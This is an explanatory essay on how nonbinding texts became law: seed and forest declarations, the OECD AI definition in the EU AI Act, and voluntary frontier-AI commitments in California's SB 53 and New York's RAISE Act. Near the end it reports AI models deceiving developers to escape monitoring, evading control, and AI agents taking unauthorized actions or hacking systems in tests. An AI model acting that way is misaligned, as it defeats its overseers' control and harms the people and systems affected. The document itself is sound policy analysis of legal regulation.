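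The Nairobi conference left two matters to FAO: farmers' rights and the seed collections that gene banks had acquired outside the new rules. Negotiations to revise the Undertaking began in November 1994. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003) gives 1993 as the date of the decision to make the Undertaking binding, but FAO still listed a voluntary agreement among the options in 1994. FAO's members confirmed only in 1999 that it would be binding.

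Negotiators finished the text in June 2001. FAO's *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources* (2001), a staff paper for the organisation's legal committee, advised replacing the word "Undertaking" because treaties do not normally use it and readers might confuse the new agreement with the old voluntary text. Governments adopted the agreement on 3 November 2001 as the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture.

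| Text | Who decides on access to seeds |
|---|---|
| Undertaking, 1983 (nonbinding) | Seeds should be available "without restriction", but each state may say how far it will comply |
| First interpretation, 1989 (nonbinding) | States may impose "minimum restrictions", for example to respect breeders' rights |
| Third resolution, 1991 (nonbinding) | Each state has sovereign rights, and developers control their unfinished material |
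| Biodiversity Convention, 1992 (treaty) | National governments |
| Plant treaty, 2001 | National governments, which agree to share a list of crops |

The 2001 treaty brought back part of the original idea on a different legal basis. It recognises that states have sovereign rights over their plant genetic resources, and the parties use those rights to put 64 crops and forage plants into a shared system. These include wheat, rice and maize, but not soybeans or tomatoes. Breeders and researchers can obtain seed from the system free or at minimal cost, but they may not claim intellectual property that limits access to the seed in the form they received. Goode's *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources*, an entry in a dictionary of trade terms, describes the treaty as a "revised and expanded Undertaking". But the shared system covers far fewer plants than the Undertaking did, and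 it depends on the consent of governments.

The drafters dropped the principle in Article 1 but kept some wording from the interpretations that had made exceptions to it. The treaty's article on farmers' rights repeats the 1989 phrase about the "enormous contribution" of farmers, and makes national governments responsible for putting those rights into practice. The treaty also keeps the 1991 rule that developers decide whether to share material they are still developing.

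### The forest treaty that governments avoided

Before the 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro, several industrial countries wanted a global convention on forests. Most developing countries opposed one, with Malaysia and India among the most outspoken. The compromise was a statement usually called the Forest Principles, whose official title begins "Non-Legally Binding". The United Nations draft of April 1992 already had that phrase in its title, so the disclaimer was not a last-minute concession.

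The argument over a treaty continued at Rio in the forest chapter of Agenda 21, the conference's action plan. India Environment Portal's *The offending paragraph.... and how it got modified* (1992) reproduces three versions of one paragraph.

1. The draft that reached Rio contained the words "negotiate an appropriate legal instrument" in square brackets, which mark text that governments have not agreed.
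2. Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed that governments consider the need for international arrangements, "including appropriate legal instruments".
3. The final version mentions "all kinds of appropriate internationally agreed arrangements" and omits the word "legal".

Opponents of a treaty had removed the only words that pointed to negotiations, but supporters could still say that the final text left the possibility open, because a treaty is one kind of international arrangement.

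The United Nations' *Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles for a Global Consensus* (1992) protects forested countries' freedom of action. It opens with Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, in its 1972 wording. The next principle gives states a "sovereign and inalienable right" to use their forests, including by converting them to other uses, according to their development needs. Another calls for removing unilateral timber import bans that conflict with international agreements.

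Nearly every recommendation uses "should". The only "shall", the document's firmest wording, is in a clause on genetic material, under which access must respect the sovereign rights of the countries where the forests grow. Developing countries thus secured for forests the same change they were obtaining for seeds.

The text also shows why a treaty would have been hard to write. It says that the international community should share the cost of conservation and that developing countries should receive "new and additional financial resources". A convention would have required rich countries to accept a duty to pay and forested countries to accept limits on clearing land. Because the statement was nonbinding, both sides could include their demands without committing themselves.

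UN talks on forests continued through the 1990s without agreement on whether to negotiate a convention. In December 2007 the General Assembly adopted the Non-Legally Binding Instrument on All Types of Forests. It set out shared goals, such as reversing the loss of forest cover, but its first principle was that the instrument is voluntary and nonbinding. In 2015 the Assembly renamed it the United Nations Forest Instrument, which removed "Non-Legally Binding" from the title but did not change its legal status.

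There is still no global forest convention, mainly because governments still disagree over sovereignty and money. Other treaties also cover parts of the subject. The Paris Agreement, for example, encourages payments to developing countries for reducing deforestation. This makes a separate convention less urgent for its supporters and easier for other governments to refuse.

### Warning signs at the time of adoption

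The two declarations failed for different reasons. Governments wrote a sweeping rule about seeds, and those who stood to lose from it first qualified it and then wrote the opposite rule into a treaty. Governments worded the Forest Principles weakly because they could not agree to have a binding rule, and the principles required so little that nobody needed to reverse them.

There were already signs in 1983 that the seed rule was in trouble. The Undertaking called its principle "universally accepted" although Canada had told the same meeting that there was "disagreement in principle" and had refused to discuss the articles one by one. The reservations concerned the central sentence and came from countries whose companies owned much of the improved seed. Without those countries, the Undertaking could open up the landraces of poor countries but not the varieties that breeders had made from them.

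Another sign was the lack of support from some countries. By March 1985, the United States and Switzerland were among the states that had told FAO they could not support the Undertaking, according to FAO's *Country and International Institutions' Response to Conference Resolution 8/83* (1985). Brazil and Ecuador, which have some of the world's richest plant life, had not replied, although both had agreed to join the commission that would oversee it. Silence is weaker evidence than a refusal, since some governments were just slow to answer.

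The title of the Forest Principles made clear that they were not legally binding, but a disclaimer alone does not show that a text will never become law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not a treaty either, but the General Assembly asked for a covenant when it adopted the declaration. At Rio, by contrast, governments deleted the words that would have started negotiations on a forest treaty.

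## The OECD definition of an AI system in European law

The Forest Principles never became a treaty, but the OECD's definition of an AI system became part of an EU law seven months after governments agreed on its current wording. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, used nearly the same words in a treaty on AI. Drafts from the EU negotiations suggest that the OECD took some of the phrases from the EU before the EU adopted the definition.

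The definition appears at the start of the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, whose ten main provisions are known as the OECD AI Principles. Five apply to everyone who develops or uses AI, and cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments, such as funding research, preparing workers for change and cooperating internationally. White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's guide to AI regulation, counted 49 adherents in April 2026.

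In a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) noted that Israel and the United Kingdom had written national principles that reflect its own. The EU and the Council of Europe instead adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word. A definition is easier to borrow than a principle because it imposes no obligations by itself. In the AI Act, however, the definition determines whether a product falls under the law.

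### Three EU drafts

According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the experts who prepared the OECD's 2019 text adapted a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook describes an intelligent agent that perceives its environment and acts on it, which probably explains why a legal definition now mentions "environments".

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 borrowed part of the OECD's definition, including the phrase "given set of human-defined objectives". But it defined an AI system as "software" developed with techniques listed in an annex, which the Commission would have had the power to update. The annex had three groups of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

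Companies can check a list quickly, but the third group included statistical methods that ordinary programs had used for decades. In comments collected in 2021 by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, one government also warned that the word "software" might leave out AI built purely in hardware. In December 2022 the Council kept only the first two groups (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*).

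The European Parliament dropped the techniques altogether in June 2023 and returned to the OECD's text, taking "machine-based system" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" from the 2019 definition. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating paper of 24 November 2023, sets the three EU drafts side by side. The table adds the OECD's two versions and the final laws.

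| Text | What an AI system is | Objectives | What it does | Environments it influences | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 (nonbinding) | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | Makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "software" made with listed techniques | "human-defined" | Generates "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Those it interacts with | Not mentioned |
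| Council draft, December 2022 | "system" using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | "human-defined" | "infers how to achieve" its objectives and produces outputs, including content | Those it interacts with | "elements of autonomy" |
| Parliament draft, June 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | Generates "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual" | Same words as OECD, 2019 |
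| OECD, November 2023 (nonbinding) | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including content | "physical or virtual" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |
| AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 (binding) | Same words | Same words | Same words | Same words | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
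| Council of Europe convention, Article 2, 2024 (treaty, not yet in force) | Same words | Same words | Same words | Same words | Same words as OECD, November 2023 |

### Influence in both directions

The OECD had to review its Recommendation by 2024, but in 2023 its members decided to update the definition urgently, before finishing the review. The OECD explained that the text had to stay accurate as generative AI spread. It also called the update a "timely occasion" to align its definition with the rules being prepared in the EU and Japan, and expected this alignment to reinforce its own "foundational position" in AI governance. It therefore had an interest in writing a definition that legislators would copy.

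The revised OECD definition contained several expressions already in the EU drafts. "Content" was in the Commission's proposal, "infers how to" in the Council's draft, and both "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" in the Parliament's. "Adaptiveness" was in none of the three. In the accompanying memorandum, the OECD said it wanted to support alignment with "several ongoing processes in the European Union". Sun and colleagues describe the result as a "bidirectional feedback loop".

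The order of publication does not prove that the OECD copied each phrase. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 members belong to the OECD, and the European Commission takes part in its work, so the same officials could have discussed a phrase at the OECD before it appeared in an EU draft.

There is stronger evidence that the EU borrowed from the OECD than the reverse. When the OECD adopted its revision on 8 November 2023, lawyers already expected the EU to use it, according to *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on a German legal website. Sixteen days later, a compromise text in the Council's negotiating paper included nearly all the new wording.

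Two details of the compromise text point to the OECD definition as its source. The Commission and the Council had both listed "content" before "predictions", but the compromise put "predictions" first, as the OECD does. It also began "An AI system is", as the OECD definition does, although definitions in the AI Act normally use "means". The final Act restored "means" but kept the new order. The definition was settled by the time the negotiators met on 6 December to argue over bans, police exceptions and foundation models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*).

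### What the new words do

The change from "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives matters most for chatbots. Developers of a chess program state its goal directly. A large language model learns much of its behaviour by imitating human text and then from people's ratings of its answers, so nobody writes down its objectives in full. Under the 2019 wording, a company could have argued that such a model had no "human-defined" objectives. Recital 12 of the AI Act adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

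Adding the word "content" to the OECD definition removed doubt about whether it covered generative AI. The old definition arguably did already, because the OECD regards text and images as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision.

The word "infers" replaced the Commission's list of techniques as the main test of what counts as AI. In its usual technical sense, inference is the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output. For example, an image classifier passes a photograph's pixels through a neural network and produces a label. If "infers" meant only that, the test would exclude very little, since a pocket calculator also turns inputs into outputs.

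Both the OECD and the EU also use "infer" for the building stage, when a system derives a model from data. Recital 12 of the AI Act names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as the techniques that make inference possible. The Council kept these two groups in 2022, so part of the abandoned list of techniques remains in the recital. Courts can use the recital to interpret the Act, but it cannot override the Act's articles.

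The remaining changes have smaller effects. "Physical" replaced "real" because the OECD considered virtual environments real too. Outputs need only be ones that "can influence" an environment, so a system can meet the definition even if nobody has acted on its advice.

"Adaptiveness" means that a system keeps changing after release, as when speech recognition adjusts to its user's voice. The OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) explains that regulators care about this because the results of tests done at release may no longer hold once the system has changed. Under the Act, a system "may" be adaptive, so one that never changes after release can still be an AI system.

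### The autonomy phrase that the OECD had dropped

In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", meaning that some systems are more independent than others. By 2023 it had noticed that readers might take the phrase to describe a single system whose autonomy changes over time, so it wrote instead that "different AI systems vary" in autonomy.

The AI Act kept the older phrase. The Parliament had used it in June 2023, when it was still the OECD's wording, and the negotiators left it in place when they added the new expressions. The OECD told its ministers that the EU had "adopted the updated OECD definition", but White & Case more accurately describes the Act's version as related, though not identical, to the OECD's.

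The Act's use of the singular also makes its definition easier to misread. The OECD's old sentence was about "AI systems", whereas Article 3(1) is about "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A very literal reader could conclude that a system with one fixed level of autonomy is not an AI system, which would exclude many of the products the Act was written for. Recital 12 supports a broader reading, explaining that the phrase means systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement".

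This explanation makes autonomy part of the Act's test for an AI system, so a machine that works only under full manual control falls outside the law. The OECD's text mentions autonomy in a second sentence, as something that varies between systems. The difference probably has little practical effect, because few systems that infer anything are likely to fail the autonomy test. But it shows that a legislator can copy a phrase that its original drafters have already found defective.

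### What falls outside the EU definition

Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Act's AI rules therefore don't cover a points formula that an employer's staff wrote to rank job applicants, even though the formula could discriminate. If the employer instead trains a model on past hiring decisions to rank applicants, which could also discriminate, the rules apply, and the model belongs to a category that the Act treats as high-risk.

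The Commission published its nonbinding guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025, four days after the Act's first prohibitions began to apply. They reject any automatic test or complete list, but identify four kinds of system that generally fall outside:

- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or calculating an average from a survey
- classical heuristics, meaning fixed rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and scores each position with a formula
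- simple predictions, such as using the average of past sales to forecast future sales
- systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, among which the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression

The Commission's chess example conflicts with the OECD's explanation of the same words. In *What is AI?* the OECD uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of an AI system whose knowledge came from human engineers. Deep Blue was a much more powerful and elaborate version of the kind of program the Commission excludes. The OECD also gives a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop" as an example of implicit objectives. If people wrote all of that system's rules, recital 12 would probably exclude it.

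Logistic regression raises a more practical problem. It estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower failing to repay, by fitting weights to past cases, and banks have long used it for credit scoring. Fitting weights to data is a simple form of machine learning, which recital 12 names as a technique that enables inference. The Commission reasons that such methods can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", a limit also taken from the recital. The Commission's passage could apply only to software that speeds up calculations, or it could exempt many credit scores. A court would have good grounds to reject the broader exemption, since the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk and does not exempt old techniques.

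The OECD had said that its definition covers systems "from simple to complex" and that "additional criteria may be needed to narrow or otherwise tailor the definition" in a specific context. It also noted that a simple system is not necessarily free of risk.

EU legislators kept the AI Act's definition of an AI system close to the OECD's broad wording and narrowed it in a recital, which the Commission then interpreted in nonbinding guidelines. A company that relies on an exclusion from the definition therefore has only the recital and the guidelines to support it, and White & Case considers that the definition "leaves room for substantial doubt". Legislators also attached most of the Act's duties to particular uses, so many products that meet the definition have few obligations or none.

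Recital 12's call for alignment with international organisations also gives lawyers a reason to cite the OECD in court. The OECD's explanations could help courts interpret a word such as "implicit", which both definitions use. They would carry less weight on whether systems based on hand-written rules count as AI, because the recital addresses that question directly.

### Systems and models

The OECD Recommendation defines an AI system but not an AI model. The AI Act sets duties for both, including separate ones for providers of general-purpose models, so lawyers need to be able to tell them apart. A model is the trained part of an AI product, and the system is the model plus the other components that let people use it, such as an interface.

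Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that other OECD papers do describe models, but inconsistently. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the environment around a system, such as a map that a robot uses to plan its route. By 2024 it described a model as a "core component" that makes inferences, which suits a language model better. The change accommodated new technology, but the older descriptions remained in use.

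Sun and colleagues argue that an open definition is appropriate in a nonbinding text but gains "regulatory significance" when a binding law refers to it. The OECD said its definition "intentionally does not address" who is liable for an AI system, but the AI Act must settle this. For instance, when a company modifies another company's product, the law has to treat the change as affecting either the model or the parts around it.

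A 2023 case under EU data protection law shows why the boundary matters. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, citing OpenAI's use of personal data to train the underlying model. It let the service return after OpenAI gave users more information. Sun and colleagues point out that the remedies applied to the service, while the personal data may have remained embedded in the model.

One proposal is that a model should consist of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else should belong to the system. The AI Act partly reduces the difficulty of separating the two by defining "general-purpose AI model", mainly by the wide range of tasks such a model can perform. But it does not define "AI model" itself, and the OECD's definition of an AI system could not fill that gap.

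### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first treaty devoted to AI. Its negotiators included the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel as well as European governments. A draft from early 2023 defined AI as algorithmic systems that perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. The final Article 2 replaces this with the OECD's text of November 2023, including its second sentence, on autonomy. The only notable difference is that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence environments, which hardly changes the meaning.

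The explanatory report published with the convention attributes the definition to the OECD's revision of 8 November 2023 and gives international cooperation as a reason for using it. The AI Act does not name the source of its definition. The convention's principles, such as transparency and accountability, also overlap with the OECD's, but these headings are common, so the overlap does not show that one text borrowed from the other.

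The convention requires states to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For other companies, a state may either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". An early draft would have covered public and private actors equally, but negotiators dropped that approach in 2023.

Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act. The treaty will therefore apply to companies in the EU under the Act's version of the definition, with its older phrase on autonomy and the exclusions in recital 12.

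The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament consented to the EU joining on 11 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026), and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified the convention, and it was not in force.

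Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify. Fifteen Council members have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU member state has signed separately, so among the current signatories the three would have to come from outside the EU.

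### Two American versions

Lawmakers in the United States have used both versions of the OECD's definition. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organises federal AI research, became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can pursue "a given set of human-defined objectives" and influence "real or virtual environments". Both phrases come from the OECD's 2019 definition. The Act's description of how systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models and use the models to formulate options closely follows the 2019 explanation by the OECD's expert group.

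Congress copied the OECD's definition into the statute, so the OECD's 2023 revision did not change the statutory wording. American courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's learned behaviour counts as pursuing "human-defined" objectives, a question the revision was meant to settle. A new Codex standard, by contrast, gains weight in trade law without any further decision by the WTO's members.

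California legislated later and used the newer OECD text. A 2024 law that gave several state statutes a common definition describes AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". Under the same definition, such a system "varies in its level of autonomy". California replaced the "varying levels" phrase that the AI Act retained, but its singular wording brought back the ambiguity that the OECD had tried to remove.

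## From voluntary frontier AI commitments to EU and state law

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses the state's version of the OECD definition of AI, but most of its other terms came from elsewhere. AI companies had been publishing policies on the severe risks of their models since 2023, and in 2024 many of them signed shared commitments at a summit in Seoul. Legislators in California and New York then made parts of those commitments compulsory. All these texts concern frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, though each law sets its own test.

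### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Under both, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and must add safeguards if the results exceed a set threshold. Until the safeguards are ready, the company holds back the model's release or, at higher thresholds, its further development. The company itself sets the thresholds and judges the results.

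In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven American companies. On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, a nonbinding list of eleven actions for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Both texts call for developers to report their systems' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

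Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. A paragraph on existing good practice repeats the earlier phrase about appropriate and inappropriate use. The eight numbered commitments then turn the idea behind the company policies into a shared promise.

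Each company committed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company would explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. Companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

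The text also has qualifiers. Companies would consult their home governments on thresholds "as appropriate", and their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar rules in places that have no frontier developer of their own. It found no binding duty on developers to evaluate models anywhere in its sample except the EU.

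Article 56 of the Act leaves the details of how to carry out these duties to codes of practice, which the Commission's AI Office encourages companies, researchers and others to draw up. The Commission published the code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025.

Signing the code is voluntary. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act until official European standards exist. The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the code as adequate on 1 August 2025. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to show but does not change a provider's duties. It also does not guarantee compliance, because only the future European standards carry a legal presumption of compliance.

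Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that signed the code. Meta, which had agreed to the Seoul commitments, refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The safety chapter requires a framework much like the one in the Seoul text. Signatories must set their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if they conclude that the risk meets them. This keeps the substance of the Seoul promise not to deploy, but uses "acceptable" in place of "intolerable". Though companies still choose the criteria, the AI Office receives the framework and can question them.

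Companies at Seoul promised to publish their frameworks, but under the code, signatories give theirs to the AI Office and publish a summary only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Researchers disagree about whether the code will shape practice outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument, from 2025, that its safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company would find it costly to build a different version for each market. The opposing argument, from 2026, is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Both may be right about different parts of the code, because selling a model abroad carries over its built-in safeguards but not the reports made to the AI Office.

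### What California made compulsory

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now contains nearly the same sentence.

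| Text | Safety framework | Releasing a dangerous model | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (nonbinding) | Publish one, with limits to protect security and business secrets | Promise not to develop or deploy if risks would exceed the company's thresholds | No deadline |
| EU code, July 2025 (voluntary, but recognised under the AI Act) | Give it to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Go ahead only if the company finds the systemic risks acceptable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
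| SB 53, September 2025 (statute) | Publish it and comply with it | No rule apart from the company's own framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 (never took effect) | Publish a "safety and security protocol" | Banned if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 (statute) | Publish it and comply with it | No rule apart from the company's own framework | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

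The words "comply with" are the largest change from the Seoul text. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This is an unusual form of incorporation by reference because the regulated company writes the document and can rewrite it. For example, a company may raise one of its thresholds if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

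SB 53 has no counterpart to the Seoul promise not to deploy dangerous models. A framework must describe thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the company must review its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but the Act leaves that decision to the company. If the framework includes a promise to withhold dangerous models, the state can enforce it. A vaguer framework is harder to violate, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove firm promises.

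Other parts of the Seoul text became vaguer. Companies no longer have to explain how they chose their thresholds or give examples. They only have to describe how they "approach" ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. New York's legislators changed this to "describes in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which gives a regulator a somewhat stronger basis for rejecting a vague framework.

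The voluntary promise to report capabilities and limitations also became narrower in law. When a company releases a model, SB 53 requires it to publish the model's "intended uses", any general restrictions on use, and details such as languages and the release date. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The AI Act requires disclosure of a model's "capabilities and limitations" to companies that build products on it, but not to the public.

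The Seoul commitments let companies withhold sensitive commercial information only where the damage from disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. SB 53 is more permissive, allowing any redaction necessary to protect trade secrets without weighing the public's interest. But it also requires the company to describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted document for five years.

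SB 53 also goes further than the Seoul text on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The voluntary texts and the statutes share few whole phrases, so the verbal link between them is weaker than these similarities suggest. One phrase they do share is "unreleased model weights". Weights are the numbers set during training, which a thief could copy to run the model. Companies promised to protect unreleased weights in the 2023 White House commitments and again at Seoul. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to describe how they protect them.

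### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed stricter wording in June 2025, three months before California acted. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of death, injury or damage on a large scale. Developers also had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

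Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

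*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reasonably describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. But the amendment removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also changed the definition of a large developer from a company that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models to one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up that trains a very powerful model before it has many customers would have been a large developer under the first version but is not one now.

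New York kept some provisions that California lacks. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, retains the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can make further rules on reporting and publication. New York's version could therefore become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

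### How much harm counts

The Seoul text did not specify how many deaths or how much damage would make a risk severe, and left each company to decide what was "intolerable". Anthropic's 2023 policy had given thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and OpenAI's framework had also referred to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Legislators chose much lower figures. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

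- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's first version set the figure at 100 people, and the amended version adopted California's 50. Neither state explains why it chose its number.

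A numerical threshold makes it harder for a company to argue that 60 deaths were tolerable, but the law does little about harm below it. If a model stole $20 million from each of 100 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but a court that treated the thefts as separate incidents would find none close to $1 billion. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with EU law, which found that SB 53 has no way to add up related incidents, no duty to report near misses and no special rule for irreversible harm.

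The line matters most for reporting. In SB 53, a "critical safety incident" generally requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model breaks into a company's database and injures nobody, the incident will often not qualify. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Act did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

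In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

The EU uses no comparable number. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its "significant impact" on the European market, which is vaguer than the American test and gives companies less certainty about which risks to plan for. But the Act's definition of a serious incident includes the death of a single person, so companies must report much smaller harms.

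### The number 10^26

The third item began as a legal requirement rather than a voluntary commitment. On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 issued the Hiroshima code, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of certain very large models to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government. Until the Commerce Department worked out a better test, the order covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

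A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days running without pause, and considerably longer in practice. Only a company with a great deal of money and hardware can do this, and it knows in advance roughly how much computing it will use.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then its wording had entered a California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 enacted the phrase word for word eight months after the revocation, and New York's amended Act repeats it. The Next Web (2026) reports that a Republican state legislator also used 10^26, a number from a Democratic president's order, in a bill on frontier developers.

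The state laws tightened the definition by counting the computing used for both the original training and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Without this rule, a company could train a model to just under the limit and do the rest of the training afterwards.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the smaller model cost more than $5 million in computing. The amended Act dropped this provision. A distilled model may be nearly as capable as the larger one while needing far less computing, so it can probably stay below the Act's computing threshold.

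Any such figure is limited because computing power measures the effort put into a model rather than what it can do. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation may then be needed. The Seoul text set no fixed figure and defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". That definition keeps up with progress, but a company cannot easily tell before training whether its model will meet it. The two tests also cover different firms. Mistral AI and Cohere, a Canadian company, both agreed to the Seoul commitments, but Schwab and colleagues place both below 10^26 based on estimates of their computing as of July 2026.

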